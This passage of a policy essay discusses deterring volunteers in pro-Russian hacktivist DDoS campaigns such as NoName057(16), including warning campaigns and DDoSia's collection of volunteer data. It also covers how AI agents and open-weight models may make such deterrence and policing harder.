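The measures that look weakest against a whole group may work quite well on its casual members. Eastwood's warnings reached about 1,100 of the roughly 4,000 supporters Eurojust thinks the group could mobilise. The police arrested two people, so the warnings probably affected far more volunteers than the arrests did. Nobody has published figures on how many supporters then quit.

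Some evidence suggests that warnings can work. In 2019 Cambridge researchers studied a British campaign that used adverts to tell people searching for DDoS-for-hire services that using one was a crime. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American ones continued to rise. Many of the customers were teenagers, who may be easier to frighten than political activists, but warnings might also deter NoName057(16)'s volunteers if they believe that joining in is harmless or anonymous.

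Recorded Future found that DDoSia sends each volunteer's computer user name, operating system and time zone to the servers of the group that runs it, so volunteers are not anonymous. Police who seize the right server could find something like a membership list. Telling volunteers this would probably deter more of them than telling them the maximum sentence, because most people worry more about getting caught than about how severe the punishment is.

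Agents make this kind of deterrence harder. A volunteer who downloads a framework and an open-weight model doesn't have to register with a group, so the police have no membership list to seize and no channel in which to post a warning. Code hosts could show a legal warning on the pages of attack frameworks, and hosting companies could send one to customers who run an exposed console. Both measures would take little effort and would barely inconvenience honest testers.

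A warning, a Telegram ban, sanctions or the removal of one copy of ARTEX is unlikely to deter someone like GTG-50029, who spent a month breaking into political organisations. To stop such a person, police would have to identify them through a server, a payment, an AI company's records or a boast, and then make an arrest in a country that allows it. Each case takes months of skilled work, which police can manage while there are few such hacktivists. If agents enable hundreds of people to do this, police will have to choose whom to pursue, and most of the others will have little reason to stop.
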